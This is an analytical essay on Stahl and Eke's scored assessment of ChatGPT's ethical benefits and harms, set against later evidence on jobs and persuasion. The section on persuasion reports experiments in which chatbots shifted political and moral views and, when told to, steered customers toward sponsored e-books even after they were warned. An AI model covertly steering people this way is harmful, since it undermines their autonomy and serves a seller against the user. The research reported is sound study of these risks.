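# Bernd Carsten Stahl and Damian Eke on the Ethics of ChatGPT and Generative AI

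## How Stahl and Eke assessed ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a chat service that the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. It runs on large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. It could converse fluently on almost any subject, and teachers, publishers and journalists soon began to argue over the consequences. In *The ethics of ChatGPT*, Stahl and Eke (2023) tried to assess those consequences systematically. They took a list of 93 ethical issues, 74 of them from methods that ethicists had developed around 2010 for judging new technologies, and estimated how much good and harm ChatGPT might do on each one.

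Bernd Carsten Stahl is professor of critical research in technology at the University of Nottingham and helped develop one of those earlier methods. When the paper came out, Damian Eke worked at De Montfort University's Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility in Leicester and had already written about ChatGPT as a threat to academic integrity. Nottingham's repository now lists both Stahl and Eke as holding posts there.

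The *International Journal of Information Management* received Stahl and Eke's manuscript on 23 April 2023, put it online on 9 September and published it as an opinion paper in its 2024 volume. While writing it, they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for "ethics AND ChatGPT" and got 25 results. The literature later grew, and *Ethical ChatGPT* (2024) reports 12,629 records for the same two words in another database, Dimensions, up to 12 May 2024. Because the databases differ, the two figures do not show how fast the literature grew.

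Stahl and Eke complained that the debate had developed ad hoc, much of it in the news media. The most common topic was authorship: whether students would hand in essays written by a machine, and whether scientists could name ChatGPT as a co-author. They also found other concerns, including lost programming jobs, disinformation, automated political lobbying, pollution and the low pay of workers in Africa and elsewhere who labelled data for OpenAI. But people raised these one at a time, and hardly anyone discussed benefits, apart from some work on teaching and a general expectation of economic growth. Organisations that wanted to use the technology, and policymakers who had to advise them, needed a broader analysis.

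The complaint applies more to the press than to the technical literature. In 2021, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company, published a list of 21 risks from language models, sorted into six groups. Stahl and Eke acknowledge the list but object that the researchers gave no detailed account of how they found the risks.

### The problem of judging a technology early

Anyone who assesses a technology soon after it appears faces Collingridge's dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, its makers can still change it easily, but nobody can foresee its effects well. By the time the effects are plain, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Philip Brey, a philosopher of technology at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, describes the same trade-off in *Ethics of Emerging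 Technology* (2017), where he points out that fundamental changes become very hard once developers have spent billions on building a technology in one way.

Stahl and Eke do not claim to escape the dilemma. They observe that governments plan using forecasts of tax revenue and population, and that partial knowledge of the future is still useful. They claim that a method can open guesses about the future to challenge but cannot make them certain.

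They also had to show that ChatGPT counts as an emerging technology, since the methods they wanted to use were made for such technologies. They argued that the system was still changing fast (OpenAI launched GPT-4, a new model for it, while they were writing) and that its uses were not yet settled. The case is less clear on Brey's definition, which reserves the term for technologies with few or no products in large-scale use, because by 2023 anyone with a web browser could try ChatGPT. The classification therefore has to rest on ChatGPT's unsettled uses, which is probably enough for this purpose, since the methods are meant to deal with that uncertainty.

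### Three methods and their lists

Brey's answer to the uncertainty is anticipatory technology ethics (ATE), which he based on three levels of analysis in *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT* (Brey, 2012). A technology is a collection of related techniques, such as those for splitting and fusing atomic nuclei. An artefact is a working product of the technology, such as a reactor or a bomb. An application is the use of an artefact for a particular purpose or in a particular setting. Some issues belong to a technology as a whole. For example, nuclear power produces waste however engineers design the plant. Other issues appear only in an application. Brey writes that in vitro fertilisation is no longer very controversial, but using it to make older women pregnant is.

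An ATE study begins with forecasting. The analyst asks engineers to describe the technology, then uses existing futures studies and expert panels to forecast the artefacts and applications that may come from it. In the next stage, identification, the analyst works out what each value on a checklist requires in practice and compares the forecasts with those requirements. Information privacy, for instance, requires that people can control access to information about themselves, so the analyst checks whether the forecast system would leave them that control. In the evaluation stage that follows, the analyst assesses how important each issue is, how likely it is to become significant in society, and where the values conflict.

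The checklist's four main headings are harms and risks, rights, distributive justice, and well-being and the common good. Brey wanted it to contain values widely accepted in society and in ethics. He warned that any such list is incomplete, and advised analysts to also search the ethics literature and to work upwards from stakeholders' values or their own moral intuitions.

Ethical impact assessment (EIA) has a more practical purpose. David Wright, of the London firm Trilateral Research and Consulting, wrote it for people who run information technology projects or make policy on them. In *A framework for the ethical impact assessment of information technology* (2010), he started from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's four principles of biomedical ethics: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. He added a heading for privacy and data protection.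 Under each heading he listed issues drawn from European Union charters and directives, earlier kinds of impact assessment and academic work. Nonmaleficence, for example, includes safety, social exclusion, isolation and discrimination.

EIA includes questions on each issue for the project manager to discuss with the people the project affects, such as whether the technology could replace human contact or whether some groups will have to pay more than others. Wright thought such discussions might have spared Google the trouble over Buzz, a social network it launched in February 2010. Google automatically built each user's network from the people they emailed, without asking, and had to change the service within days.

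The remaining method came from ETICA (Ethical Issues of Emerging ICT Applications), a European research project on information and communication technology. According to the project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's website for research results, researchers read government and funding documents and publications from research institutions to identify technologies likely to matter within 10 to 15 years. A team at Delft University of Technology then collected what scholars of computer ethics had written about each one. The team found a good deal on artificial intelligence and robotics but almost nothing on quantum computing. Privacy and autonomy came up for most of the technologies.

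Stahl and Eke refer to ten technologies in ETICA, but CORDIS lists eleven under a heading that gives the number as ten. To group ETICA's issues, they relied on a later article, Stahl, Timmermans and Flick's *Ethics of Emerging Information and Communication Technologies* (2017), which has six categories, from conceptual issues to the role of humans.

### From four lists to two scores

To merge the methods' lists of issues, Stahl and Eke reduced each one to a single column. They kept a category heading where they thought it added something and dropped it where the issues beneath already covered it. For example, they listed the ETICA categories "uncertainty of outcomes" and "role of humans" as issues, but dropped Wright's "nonmaleficence". They kept everything below Brey's four main headings, and added the guiding questions from EIA and ETICA to the spreadsheet as comments.

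All three lists date from the early 2010s, and none of their makers had AI specifically in mind. To fill possible gaps, Stahl and Eke added a list from *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, a study the European Parliament published in 2020. They chose it over several other lists of AI issues because a group of academics had compiled it to cover whatever might concern the Parliament and, by implication, European citizens. It introduced subjects such as the labour market, the financial system, criminal law and energy use.

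The appendices to the paper show the result:

| Origin of the issues | Basis of the original list | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| ETICA | Ethics literature on a set of emerging technologies | 15 |
| EIA | Principles of biomedical ethics, plus privacy and data protection | 25 |
| ATE | Values from the philosophical ethics of technology | 34 |
| European Parliament | Academics' survey of AI's effects on society | 19 |
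| Total | | 93 |

The list still contains duplicates. Autonomy appears three times, once from each of the older methods, and nine entries have "privacy" in their names. Stahl and Eke call the issues "partly overlapping".

Before scoring anything they had to decide what ChatGPT could do. Stahl and Eke named six characteristics that might give rise to ethical concerns:

- it produces high-quality text that readers often cannot identify as the output of an AI;
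- it can carry on a dialogue about a very broad range of topics;
- it can adapt its output to a particular style of language;
- developers can probably combine it with other channels, such as voice (in early 2023 this was an assumption);
- it learns from interaction, and so can improve;
- it rests on a language model whose training data are large but limited.

For the scoring, they narrowed these features down to the ability to produce text that passes as human, to learn and to interact seamlessly with people. They considered only the immediate consequences of these features. For example, ChatGPT could hold a telephone conversation with someone who does not know that a machine is speaking, which a company, a fraudster or a political campaign could exploit. They also assumed that ChatGPT would be free to everyone and that its contributions to conversations would be highly reliable. Both assumptions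 affect the results, and they knew that both were open to doubt. OpenAI was already selling a better version for 20 dollars a month, and the system sometimes "hallucinated", producing fluent but false statements.

Then they went through the spreadsheet issue by issue. For each of the 93 they wrote a short narrative on how ChatGPT might affect it for better and for worse, with the applications they had in mind. They gave the benefit a likelihood (1 for low, 2 for medium, 3 for high) and a severity on the same scale, and did likewise for the harm. Severity, in the case of a benefit, just means its size. The calculation is:

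benefit score = likelihood of benefit × severity of benefit

harm score = likelihood of harm × severity of harm

net score = benefit score − harm score

Each of the first two scores can only be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 9, so the net score runs from −8 to +8. A positive net score means the expected good outweighs the expected harm.

An example with invented reasoning and numbers shows the arithmetic for "isolation and substitution of human contact", an issue from Wright's framework. An analyst might write that ChatGPT could help a housebound person keep up a correspondence, and give this benefit a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 2, for a score of 2 × 2 = 4. The same analyst might fear that some lonely people will start talking to it instead of to friends, and give this harm a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 3, for a score of 2 × 3 = 6. The net score is 4 − 6 = −2, so the issue is on balance a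 concern, though not an extreme one.

Stahl and Eke checked each other's work for consistency and plausibility, and the paper links to the full spreadsheet so that others can dispute their reasoning. They also used ChatGPT while writing, incorporated some of its output into the narratives and made a record of the exchanges available. They describe the scores as their own interpretation, not as objective truths.

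### What they left out of Brey's method

Stahl and Eke took the checklist from ATE, along with its vocabulary of levels, which they use to class ChatGPT as an artefact within the technology of natural language processing. They left out the forecasting, which is a large omission because Brey held that any sound approach to emerging technology must include futures studies as a central part.

Brey distinguished a generic approach from a forecasting approach. In the generic approach, the ethicist reasons from features that the technology will have in nearly any form. For example, people knew early on that nuclear energy would produce radioactive waste. In the forecasting approach, the ethicist projects particular devices and uses, such as nanoparticles that carry a drug to its target in the body, and asks which issues would arise if the projection came true. Five years later, Brey wrote that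 generic claims are reliable because they involve little speculation, but they cover only a small set of issues.

Stahl and Eke reason mainly about the technology in general. Their narratives mention particular applications, but these are examples that occurred to them rather than results of a forecast. They give two reasons for this shortcut. Much of the work in the established methods goes into identifying emerging technologies, and they had already chosen theirs. They also wanted only to list the issues as fully as possible, so they could stop before considering how to address them.

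The argument that ChatGPT was already a defined technology holds against ETICA, whose researchers spent much of their effort on finding technologies. It does not really answer Brey, because in ATE, too, the analyst can start from a given technology and use forecasting to work out its future products and uses. Nobody knew what ChatGPT's uses would be, and Stahl and Eke themselves call the number of possible applications close to infinite. Brey uses the example of "ambient intelligence", meaning rooms and devices that sense people and respond to them, to show what a study of applications can add. A device that asks its user for consent may be unobjectionable unless the user is a young child, who cannot give it. Stahl and Eke leave this kind of analysis to later studies of particular industries and fields of use.

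Stahl and Eke's choice to stay close to ChatGPT's known capabilities was defensible. The product had been public for five months when they submitted the paper, and Brey concedes that foresight studies have often been completely wrong and that nobody has yet tested the current methods thoroughly. But the choice left them explaining 93 quite different issues with a handful of general features.

Stahl and Eke take the fact that the three methods cite one another as a sign that combining them is legitimate, but Brey discussed the other two, EIA and ETICA, largely to say where they fall short. He objected that Wright, in setting out EIA, did not explain how to forecast products and consequences, so EIA suits a concrete project with a known design and context better than a technology full of unknowns. He considered ETICA possibly the most elaborate and promising approach to date, and he borrowed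 its stages of analysis. But he found that its researchers had drawn their ethical issues mainly from texts with no basis in futures research, and that many of their analyses dealt only with generic properties. The last criticism applies equally to the assessment of ChatGPT. These objections do not make it wrong to pool the methods' lists, which closely resemble each other, but they do make mutual citation weak evidence that the methods fit together.

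By the time the paper appeared, other researchers had proposed changes to ATE itself. Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) had tried the method in TechEthos, a European project on climate engineering, digital extended reality and neurotechnologies. In *From speculation to reality*, they reported that foresight needed to be an integral part of the work, that the method relied on experts and neglected the wider public, that it was unclear which time horizons analysts should consider, and that the concern with harms had left too little attention for benefits.

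Their revision replaces likely futures with plausible ones. They argue that calling a future likely raises the question "according to whom?", whereas a set of contrasting, internally coherent scenarios lets people with different values say what they would find desirable. They also want analysts to study the stories through which the public understands technology, such as the rich getting richer and the poor getting poorer, and to use those stories when seeking out stakeholders. They are wary of checklists because a list that works well in hospital routine may fit badly where the science and its uses are still uncertain.

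Stahl and Eke made the same correction on benefits as Umbrello and colleagues, giving every issue a benefit score as well as a harm score. Unlike Umbrello and colleagues, they expressed likelihood as a number. The two of them made every estimate themselves. They list this as a limitation and expect that repeating the study with more stakeholders would probably change the balance of benefits and risks.

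## The benefits and harms they found, and the evidence since

Stahl and Eke gave 11 of the 93 issues the top score of 9 for benefit, meaning they expected the benefit to be large and probable. They gave 30 issues the same score for harm, which they expected to be severe and probable.

### The benefits

The issues with the top benefit score are:

- health and bodily harm;
- the labour market;
- the financial system;
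- sustainability;
- animal rights and welfare;
- beneficence;
- people's ability to think for themselves and form their own opinions;
- support for vital social institutions;
- the role of humans;
- perceptions of technology;
- collective human identity and the good life.

Stahl and Eke call this group "very eclectic" and think its issues have breadth in common. Most are large matters, such as health or finance, rather than particular problems, and they depend on many people working together across society. Those people have to understand each other but often use different vocabularies. ChatGPT can translate between vocabularies, so it could help them communicate and thereby improve the system as a whole. A hospital, for example, might use it to turn a specialist's report into a letter the patient can follow.

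Stahl and Eke explain how ChatGPT could help but not why the help would be large. Poor communication is only one of a health service's problems, and clearer letters do little for a hospital with too few nurses. The argument also fits some issues better than others. Animals can't use ChatGPT, so they could benefit only through the people who farm them, treat them or make laws about them. Beneficence means doing good in general, so its top score adds little to the other ten. Stahl and Eke concede that such broad concepts leave the analyst a lot of room for interpretation. In support, they cite publications on how tourism, healthcare, transport and agriculture could use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

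### The harms

Stahl and Eke sort the 30 issues with the top harm score into four groups. The social justice and rights group includes damage to the moral foundations of society, such as a shared view of justice and a fair distribution of goods. It also includes social exclusion and digital divides (inequalities in people's access to digital technology or ability to benefit from it).

Another group, individual needs, includes safety, autonomy, informed consent and the avoidance of harm. ChatGPT's ability to pass as a person matters a great deal here, because someone who does not know that a machine is asking the questions has not really consented to the conversation.

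Environmental harms form their own group, although they do not follow from the features that Stahl and Eke used to predict ChatGPT's effects. For example, a chatbot's ability to write like a human is not enough to work out how much electricity a data centre uses. The concern is an older one about AI in general, and the European Parliament's list has entries for natural resources, pollution and waste, and energy. Sustainability is also among the 11 top benefits.

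Of the four groups, Stahl and Eke explain culture and identity the least. Some of the open questions they discuss may be relevant to it. Long use of chatbots could change people's view of what it means to be human, and people might stop caring whether they are talking to a person or a machine. Stahl and Eke think people might instead insist more firmly on knowing. They also say that some issues would fit into more than one group.

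### Where they expected harm to outweigh benefit

The net score, benefit minus harm, can obscure large effects that offset each other. An issue scored 9 for benefit and 9 for harm would come out at zero, the same as an issue on which Stahl and Eke expected hardly any effect.

The issues with positive net scores, such as physical health and animal rights, mostly concern the external world. Physical health scores well because ChatGPT could assist with telemedicine, clinical decisions and disease surveillance. Stahl and Eke reason that a system that only produces language can do harm in these areas, but not the immediate harm a robot might do. They judge that the benefits would probably outweigh the harms.

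For health, this judgement depends heavily on their assumption that ChatGPT is highly reliable. A fluent answer that gives the wrong dose can injure a patient, even though a person hands over the pills. Stahl and Eke say that the system's false statements could raise serious ethical problems in healthcare, so the positive score is less secure than the contrast with robots suggests.

Many of the negative net scores are for issues that concern relations between people, such as responsibility and accountability, social solidarity, inclusion and exclusion, justice between generations, bias and digital divides. The paper explains two of these scores in some detail.

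Stahl and Eke suggest that ChatGPT could improve accountability by helping people understand complicated situations and by generating text that strengthens the procedures they use to hold others to account. But powerful actors can use the same ability to confuse public debate and avoid responsibility. A company facing an inquiry, for instance, could answer each question with hundreds of pages of plausible explanation. Stahl and Eke consider this kind of use much more likely than the helpful kind.

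Both possibilities follow from what ChatGPT can do, but the claim that the harmful one will prevail does not, and Stahl and Eke present it as something they "felt". Supporting that claim would require showing that generated text helps the people who evade scrutiny more than the people who carry it out. That is uncertain, since a journalist can also use a language model to search the company's hundreds of pages. The outcome probably depends on whether the technology reduces the effort of producing misleading text more than the effort of checking it.

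Stahl and Eke's reasoning on digital divides starts similarly. ChatGPT could give a voice to people who lack one, for example by helping someone with little schooling write to a landlord or a court. But even if everyone had free access, they expect the largest gains to go to companies with the resources to adopt new technology, and to individuals with the education and the financial and intellectual independence to see and take opportunities. They conclude that the harm will "vastly overshadow" the good.

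The argument that free access does not produce equal benefit is sound, because people differ in what they can do with the same tool. The prediction that the gap in benefit will follow existing social divisions rests on past experience with digital technology in Western societies. That experience is a reasonable guide, but users can ask ChatGPT in ordinary language how to use it, which they could not do with many earlier technologies.

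Stahl and Eke add that profit-seeking companies will favour applications that earn a return over those that help underserved communities. If so, their forecast is too mild, because it assumes free access. Their conclusion also depends on a value judgement, because a technology can widen the gap between rich and poor while making both better off. Someone who cares only about how well off the poor are, and not about the gap, would not count that as a harm.

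### Jobs

Stahl and Eke list the labour market among the 11 top benefits, but they also mention job losses as a harm that may require government action. American data from 2026 support the concern about job losses more than the expected benefit, but are not conclusive.

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers estimated that if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019, there would have been about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. There were about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to employers not hiring rather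 than to layoffs.

This shortfall assumes that the old trend would have continued. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Their figures on job advertisements come closer to isolating the effect of AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. But if the hiring boom was strongest in those industries, its end could produce the same pattern.

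Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect of AI on unemployment among recent graduates, where many people expected to see it first. They used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to measure how recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 had changed from earlier summers. They compared this with the change for older graduates and for young workers without a degree. A general slowdown should affect those groups too, so a rise among recent graduates alone would point to a cause particular to them. They found no significant rise. Counting people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' unemployment rate, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

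Reports from September 2026 that separate graduates by subject are gloomier. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports that some recent graduates, especially in computer science and related fields, face a market as hard as that of a major recession. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors*, describes graduates who have settled for lower-paid work in shops and restaurants. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, considers the evidence for AI's role stronger than before but says the correction in technology hiring may also be a cause. The three reports appeared within a week and may draw on the same research, so they should not count as three independent findings.

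These results are compatible, because an average over all graduates can hide a bad market in a few subjects, and unemployment figures do not count a programmer who takes a job in a shop. The evidence therefore does not yet show how much AI has affected employment. It does not support the forecast of a large benefit for the labour market, but it does not refute it either, because job counts leave out productivity and wages.

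### Persuasion

Stahl and Eke named autonomy among the most serious concerns, and mentioned persuading voters and customers as a use that some people would call legitimate and others misuse. The later evidence on this is much stronger.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments comprising 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the main design, a participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader, and rated the proposal again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

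The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000, but the AI was still more persuasive. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but this did not significantly improve their results.

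| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (percentage points) | AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

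Other experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond British policy debates. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people, in which chatbots changed political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations made people judge breaches of moral norms more leniently or more strictly, depending on which side the chatbot took, and the shifts were larger two weeks later.

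*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment on how chatbots influence customers. Participants browsed a catalogue of e-books and chose one to keep. When the researchers told the chatbot to steer people towards sponsored titles, 61.2% chose one, far more than when the sponsored titles were only listed among the options. The steering still worked when the researchers warned participants about it and labelled the sponsored books.

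This last result matters for Stahl and Eke's reasoning, which relies a good deal on people mistaking a machine for a human. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes two studies in which the messages were persuasive even though the researchers told every participant that they were talking to an AI.

The evidence supports the forecast that chatbots can influence what people think and choose. It is less clear how much they will change opinion outside experiments. Participants in these studies had agreed to hold a conversation, and David Rand, one of the researchers in the AIhub report, points out that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it. He thinks getting people to engage is hard. Persuasion becomes a harm when the facts are false or the persuader hides their purpose, but changing someone's mind does not always reduce their autonomy.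 A person who drops a belief after reading accurate facts may be thinking more independently than before, and forming one's own opinions is one of the issues that Stahl and Eke gave the top benefit score.

The findings also bear on accountability, because an advantage that depends on the quantity of text fits the worry that powerful actors will drown out criticism with large amounts of it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that success in persuasion could come to depend on access to the most capable AI. But their experiments measured one-to-one persuasion, not confusion in public debate, and did not test what happens when both sides have such a system.

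### Unequal benefits and energy use

The forecast on digital divides covers who benefits from generative AI as well as who has access to it, so figures on use by country, income or education can test only part of the forecast. Higher use of ChatGPT among university graduates than among other people would fit the forecast, but confirming all of it would also require evidence that graduates benefit more.

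The evidence on jobs and the experiment with electronic books leave Stahl and Eke's forecast on digital divides undecided. They expected educated people to do best, yet the workers who may be losing most are graduates looking for a first white-collar job. People who already have such jobs have mostly kept them, if the Burning Glass researchers are right that the shortfall comes from reduced hiring. The pattern therefore goes against the forecast when workers are compared by education, but agrees with it when they are compared by position in the labour market. The experiment supports the claim about companies more directly, because a seller that controls the chatbot can use the customer's conversation for its own profit.

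The forecast on energy is hard to test for another reason. Stahl and Eke rated environmental harm as high without giving a quantity, such as an amount of electricity or carbon dioxide. A rise in data centres' electricity use would be consistent with their rating, but it would not confirm it without an agreed level at which the harm counts as high. One would also need to know how much of the rise comes from language models and how much energy their use saves elsewhere. The savings matter because the top benefit score for sustainability implies that they could be large.

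## How far the scored list can be trusted

Later evidence can test only a few of the scores, so confidence in the rest depends on the method. Stahl and Eke consider their approach "rigorous and comprehensive", partly because their spreadsheet is open to inspection. They also compared their list with what others were writing about language models.

### Agreement with other lists

Stahl and Eke began the comparison with three journal papers from 2023: an editorial on how authors, reviewers and editors in data science should use generative AI, guidelines for its use in information systems research, and a research agenda for the hotel and tourism industry. The editorial alone raised more than a dozen concerns, including authorship, privacy, intellectual property and the reliability of peer review. Stahl and Eke could place all of these concerns within their own analysis, which they concluded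 was broader in scope than the debate at the time.

Stahl and Eke then compared their own issues with DeepMind's 21 risks and found a good deal of overlap. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) divides those risks into discrimination and toxic language, leaks of sensitive information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from conversing with a humanlike system, and a mixed group that includes automation, unequal access and environmental damage.

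Their last comparison was with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and its accompanying system card, which describe the model's risks and safeguards. Both documents contain a figure with example prompts asking for help with things like murder, money laundering and making weapons. An early version of GPT-4 answered these prompts, but the launched version refused. Stahl and Eke tried ChatGPT in April 2023 and got similar refusals. Their list included or implied every problem in the figure, which they took as confirmation that their analysis was valid.

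These comparisons show that the list covers a lot, but not that the scores are right, because Stahl and Eke compared only the topics, not the seriousness assigned to them in each source. The DeepMind list would have been of little use for checking the scores anyway, because Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk as observed or anticipated but did not rank the risks. They also left out benefits, so their list cannot be used to confirm any of the 11 top benefits or any net score.

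Headings like "harms to society", "justice" and "uncertainty of outcomes" also make broad coverage easy, because it is hard to think of a concern that would not fit under one of them. For instance, a request for help with a murder belongs under "health and bodily harm", but OpenAI would not have known from that heading to test whether its model gives such help.

The same example suggests that a topic can appear on two lists but carry different weight on each. Stahl and Eke gave physical health a positive net score, partly because they thought a language system would not immediately harm it. OpenAI considered dangerous advice serious enough to build safeguards against it. Both judgments can be right if the safeguards work, but the system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes them as limited and "brittle in some cases".

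Stahl and Eke set out to broaden a narrow debate, and for that purpose coverage matters more than exact ranking. In 2023 there was no agreed ranking to check theirs against. They also concede that other people using the same method could plausibly reach different results, and say they would welcome that. These points defend the list well, but the paper's main findings, including the 30 top harms, come from the scores, which need separate support.

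### Repeated issues

The counts of 30 top harms and 11 top benefits depend on how finely the list divides each subject. Stahl and Eke merged the older lists without removing all the repeats. The result has three entries for autonomy, two for informed consent and three for responsibility or accountability. It also has three for unfair discrimination, named "discrimination and social sorting", "nondiscrimination and equal treatment" and "bias".

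Suppose an analyst thinks that people cannot really consent to a conversation with a machine that passes as human, and that this is both likely and serious. A consistent analyst would give both entries for informed consent a 9, so one concern would be counted as two top harms. But the financial system has only one entry, although someone could have split it into banking, insurance and pensions.

The two totals therefore don't show that ChatGPT does nearly three times as much harm as good. Stahl and Eke do not claim this, and they sort the harms into four groups, which makes the repeats less misleading. They also had a reason to keep similar entries. Even when two entries have almost identical names, their definitions and guiding questions may prompt an analyst to think of different things.

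The repeats could even help check the scoring, just as researchers sometimes repeat a question in a questionnaire to see whether people answer consistently. If the three entries for autonomy have similar scores, the analysts probably applied their scale consistently, but if the scores differ widely, either the definitions differ or the scoring is erratic. Stahl and Eke do not report such a check, but anyone can do it with their spreadsheet.

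### Multiplying the levels

The labels low, medium and high put effects in order, but do not fix the distances between them. By coding the levels as 1, 2 and 3, Stahl and Eke count a highly severe harm as only one and a half times as bad as a medium one. Someone who thinks that the highest level deserves more weight could just as reasonably code the levels as 1, 2 and 5. The scores would then change as follows:

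| Likelihood and severity, in either order | Score with levels 1, 2, 3 | Score with levels 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low and low | 1 | 1 |
| Low and medium | 2 | 2 |
| Low and high | 3 | 5 |
| Medium and medium | 4 | 4 |
| Medium and high | 6 | 10 |
| High and high | 9 | 25 |

With the original numbers, an effect of high likelihood and low severity scores 3 × 1 = 3, below an effect that is medium on both scales, which scores 2 × 2 = 4. With the new numbers, the first effect scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the second still scores 4, so their order reverses even though the judgments about their likelihood and severity haven't changed.

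The same 11 benefits and 30 harms stay at the top after this recoding, because the highest level multiplied by itself gives the largest possible product whenever the numbers assigned to the levels rise from low to high.

Net scores are less secure, because changing the numbers can change their sign. For example, an issue might have a benefit that is very likely but small, and a harm that is medium on both scales. Its net score is 3 − 4 = −1 with the original numbers and 5 − 4 = +1 with the new ones. But an issue with the top score for harm and a lower score for benefit has a negative net score under every such coding. Digital divides, one of the top harms, is an example, though how far its harm exceeds its benefit still depends on the numbers chosen.

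Stahl and Eke justify the multiplication by pointing out that risk managers commonly do the same. The distances between the levels are still arbitrary, but rough scores may be good enough for choosing topics to discuss.

In *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025), Eline de Jong, who works on the ethics of quantum technology at the University of Amsterdam, raises a deeper doubt about multiplying probability by impact when nobody knows the probabilities. The paper counts ATE and ETICA among the methods that assess future outcomes, which become more suitable as a technology matures. For a young technology, de Jong prefers to study the promises and expectations that people already attach to it. By this standard, Stahl and Eke were better placed than someone scoring quantum computers would be, since they could at least use the product they were judging.

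De Jong also observes that an unlikely outcome may deserve serious attention if its impact would be vast. A three-point scale cannot capture this, because a remote chance of catastrophe scores 1 × 3 = 3, the same as a trivial effect that is almost certain and less than a moderate effect that is moderately likely.

### Two scorers, and a later study of Africa

Other analysts might have chosen different levels. Stahl and Eke reviewed each other's work, which helps to catch slips but also tends to smooth out disagreements before readers can see them. If two people score separately and publish both sets of scores, readers can see how much the scores depend on who assigns them.

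In *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman (2020) distinguish between missing knowledge, doubt about whether the analyst has considered the right factors, and chance. More scorers could help with the first two. A hospital administrator or a teacher may know facts that two university researchers do not, and may think of effects that would not occur to them. More scorers would not remove chance. They also would not settle what counts as a harm, because people disagree about that even when they accept the same facts, but a wider group would bring the disagreement into the open.

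Nanayakkara and colleagues suspected that computer scientists who assess their own inventions lean towards optimism. Stahl and Eke did not invent ChatGPT, and ethicists may well lean towards pessimism. Stahl and Eke require a benefit score for every issue, which gives some protection against this.

Wakunuma and Eke (2024), in *Africa, ChatGPT, and Generative AI Systems*, applied the combination of ATE, EIA and ETICA to Africa, and stressed bias, justice between generations, exploited labour and cultural diversity. They did not score the issues again, but took those with "a total score of 3 and above" from the 2023 spreadsheet and discussed them in an African context. Since they reused the scores, and Eke co-wrote both papers, their study gives the original scores no independent support.

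Wakunuma and Eke don't make clear which score they used to select the issues. "Total" can hardly mean the net score, because Stahl and Eke had judged that two of the selected issues, bias and justice between generations, would suffer more harm than benefit. Wakunuma and Eke say they were looking for issues with high positive scores, so they probably meant the benefit score. If so, the threshold is low, because even a slight benefit reaches it if it is likely enough.

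The study is more valuable for what it adds to the general assessment. Wakunuma and Eke point out that the internet, where developers get most of their training text, often lacks data representing African cultures and languages. A model can therefore repeat prejudices about Africa and serve its people badly. They argue that with better data, the same technology could reduce bias and help preserve African languages through dictionaries and translation apps, a benefit that the heading "bias" does not suggest.

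They also treat the reported exploitation of African workers who labelled data for OpenAI as the most critical labour issue. Stahl and Eke had mentioned these workers, but they based their scores on what ChatGPT can do, and nobody can infer from that how much the people who prepared the data earned. The DeepMind list has the same gap because Weidinger and colleagues covered how language models operate and deliberately left out the working conditions of data labellers.

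Conditions in Africa also gave Wakunuma and Eke good reason to change the scores. They describe frequent power cuts, unreliable internet access and high costs, which make it less likely that a farmer or a patient in a remote area will benefit from a chatbot. Yet they kept likelihoods that Stahl and Eke had assigned with no particular region in mind, or had based partly on experience in Western societies. Wakunuma and Eke can reply that they used the scores only to choose topics, and they admit that their study reflects only the views of academics.

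A real test would need people from different countries and occupations to score the issues separately before discussing them. If nearly all expected severe harm from digital divides but disagreed about accountability, readers would know to rely more on the score for digital divides.

### Counting what scholars write about

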